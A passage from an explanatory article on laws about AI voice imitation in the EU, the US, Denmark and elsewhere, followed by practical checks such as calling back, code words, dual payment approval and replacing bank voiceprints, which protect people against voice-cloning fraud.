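| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Publishers of imitations, some toolmakers | Yes, on publication |
| Danish copyright bill | Introduced October 2026 | People who share imitations, and platforms | Would apply on sharing |

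### The European Union's duty to disclose

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable form. Deployers, who use the system in their work, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical works.

An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed several deadlines in the Act, but Article 50 still applied from 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, now past, to add the machine-readable mark, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. The European Commission adopted guidelines on the Article 50 duties on 20 July (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. The maximum fine is €15 million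 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.

The Act exempts systems from its marking requirement if they don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A voice converter keeps the words but changes who seems to be speaking, which is hard to call a minor alteration, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Anonymised speech in an invented voice also needs the mark because it is synthetic audio, but it usually isn't a deepfake under the Act, because a deepfake has to resemble an existing person, place or event.

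The EU AI Act's general exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, so a developer who puts an open converter on the market still has to mark its output. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone who downloads the converter and converts a friend's voice for a birthday joke has no duty under the Act to label the result. The labelling duty wouldn't stop fraudsters either, because they would ignore it.

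### The United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled on 8 February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden call, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use one therefore need the prior consent of the person they call, except in emergencies and for certain exempt calls. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

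The FCC ruling on automated calls requires consent from the person who answers the phone. A company could copy an actor's voice without asking and call only customers who had agreed to automated calls, and the ruling would not protect the actor.

For calls to mobile phones, the statute has no exception for private individuals and doesn't require a mass campaign, so someone at home with an open text-to-speech model can break it with a single call. It is less clear whether the statute covers live conversion, because the listener hears generated sound but a person is speaking every word, and the FCC's ruling was mainly a response to robocalls. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this statute in private lawsuits, so a court could disagree with the FCC's ruling on either point.

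The version of the NO FAKES bill introduced in April 2025 would give people a federal right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, and the right would continue after death. They could sue anyone, including a private individual, who knowingly publishes an unauthorised replica, but someone who makes one without publishing it would largely escape liability. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a notice. The bill has exceptions for news, commentary and parody. It also targets products designed mainly to replicate specific people without permission, so it probably would not cover a general voice converter.

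Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated, and covers everyone, not only musicians. A person who knowingly makes an unauthorised imitation available to the public can be sued. So can someone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations, though developers of open converters will probably reply that their tools have many other uses.

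California's rule on contracts comes closest to addressing the narrator's problem. Since January 2025, a contract term that lets a company replace a performer's own work with a digital replica has been unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated it for the performer. New York has a similar law. These rules bind employers and producers, but don't cover a stranger who copies a voice with an open model.

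The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images published without consent. It covers only visual content, so it does not apply to fabricated audio-only sexual recordings.

### Denmark and its neighbours

Denmark plans to put the protection in its Copyright Act. Most of the parties in parliament agreed on the idea in June 2025, and that October the Danish Ministry of Culture notified the EU of a draft, *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025). The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still gave 1 July 2026 as the expected starting date. The government missed that date, and culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. She hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

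The Danish draft law would forbid making realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance available to the public without that person's consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and would cover foreigners as well as Danes. A second provision would cover imitations of artists' performances. A private person who shared a converted recording without consent would break the rule, whatever software they used, but someone who made one at home and kept it private would not.

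Satire, parody and social criticism are exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Stampe told B.T. that the line would be hard to draw and that the courts would have to decide. As with the comedian's clip, the recording alone won't be enough to decide whether an imitation is exempt.

Under the 2025 agreement, as the law firm Stones Law describes it, a person who breaks the rule by posting an imitation faces no fine or prison sentence. Authorities can instead fine platforms that fail to remove the content, and victims can seek compensation under ordinary civil law. That could help someone whose voice was imitated in a fake confession spreading on social media, but not the target of a private phone call, because there is no post to remove.

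Cyprus's parliament added a comparable right to its copyright law sooner, in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. In France, according to the IP Helpdesk, it is a criminal offence to distribute a generated imitation of someone's voice or image without consent when its artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated. The French offence can apply to a private person, whereas China puts the labelling duty mainly on service providers.

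Older laws therefore pose a greater risk to a fraudster who runs an open model. Prosecutors can bring charges like those in the New York case whether the caller used a voice converter or imitated the voice unaided.

### Checks that don't depend on the voice

Legal penalties and takedowns come after an imitation has been used, so people who take calls need a way to check a request before acting on it. The most useful checks work equally well whether the voice is a perfect copy, a poor copy or a human mimic.

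The simplest check is to hang up and call the person on a number already in one's contacts. A number supplied during the call or in the message before it is useless for this, because the fraudster may answer it. Caller ID is no proof either, since callers can falsify it. The mother in the fake kidnapping case learned the truth as soon as she called her daughter. A caller who insists that the victim stay on the line is preventing this check, so that demand is a reason to hang up. If the person doesn't answer, a relative or colleague may know where they are.

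Families can also agree on a code word, as the FBI recommended in December 2024. The word should be impossible to find online, and the person called should ask for it without giving hints. A frightened relative may forget it, though, so calling back is the better check when there is time. Questions about shared knowledge can also verify a caller, without preparation. In 2024, a Ferrari executive ended a call from a fake chief executive by asking which book the real one had recently recommended.

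Companies can require a second person to approve large payments. In the earlier calculation, 12 companies in 1,000 paid because one employee in five failed to check. If a second approver checked separately and also had a one-in-five chance of letting the payment through, two or three companies would pay. If the second approver took the first one's word that the boss had called, the number would still be 12. At Fideuram, the order to pay came from the chairman, so the other people in the chain offered no protection unless one of them was allowed to question it. The rule needs to apply to a company's most senior staff, because fraudsters are most likely to copy their voices.

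Banks that use voice as a password face the same problem, except that a synthetic voice has to get past software instead of an employee. In 2023 a Motherboard journalist got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a synthetic copy of his voice. OpenAI called on banks to phase out voice authentication when it presented Voice Engine the following year, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was alarmed that some institutions still accepted voiceprints. The tests of speaker verifiers support that concern.

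A bank can replace the voiceprint with approval in its app, a physical security key or a call back to the registered number. These methods are less convenient for customers who can't easily use a smartphone, some of whom chose voice authentication for that reason, so a bank that drops it needs to offer them another way to verify their identity. The bank can still analyse voices in the background and ask further questions when there is a mismatch, without granting access on the basis of a match.
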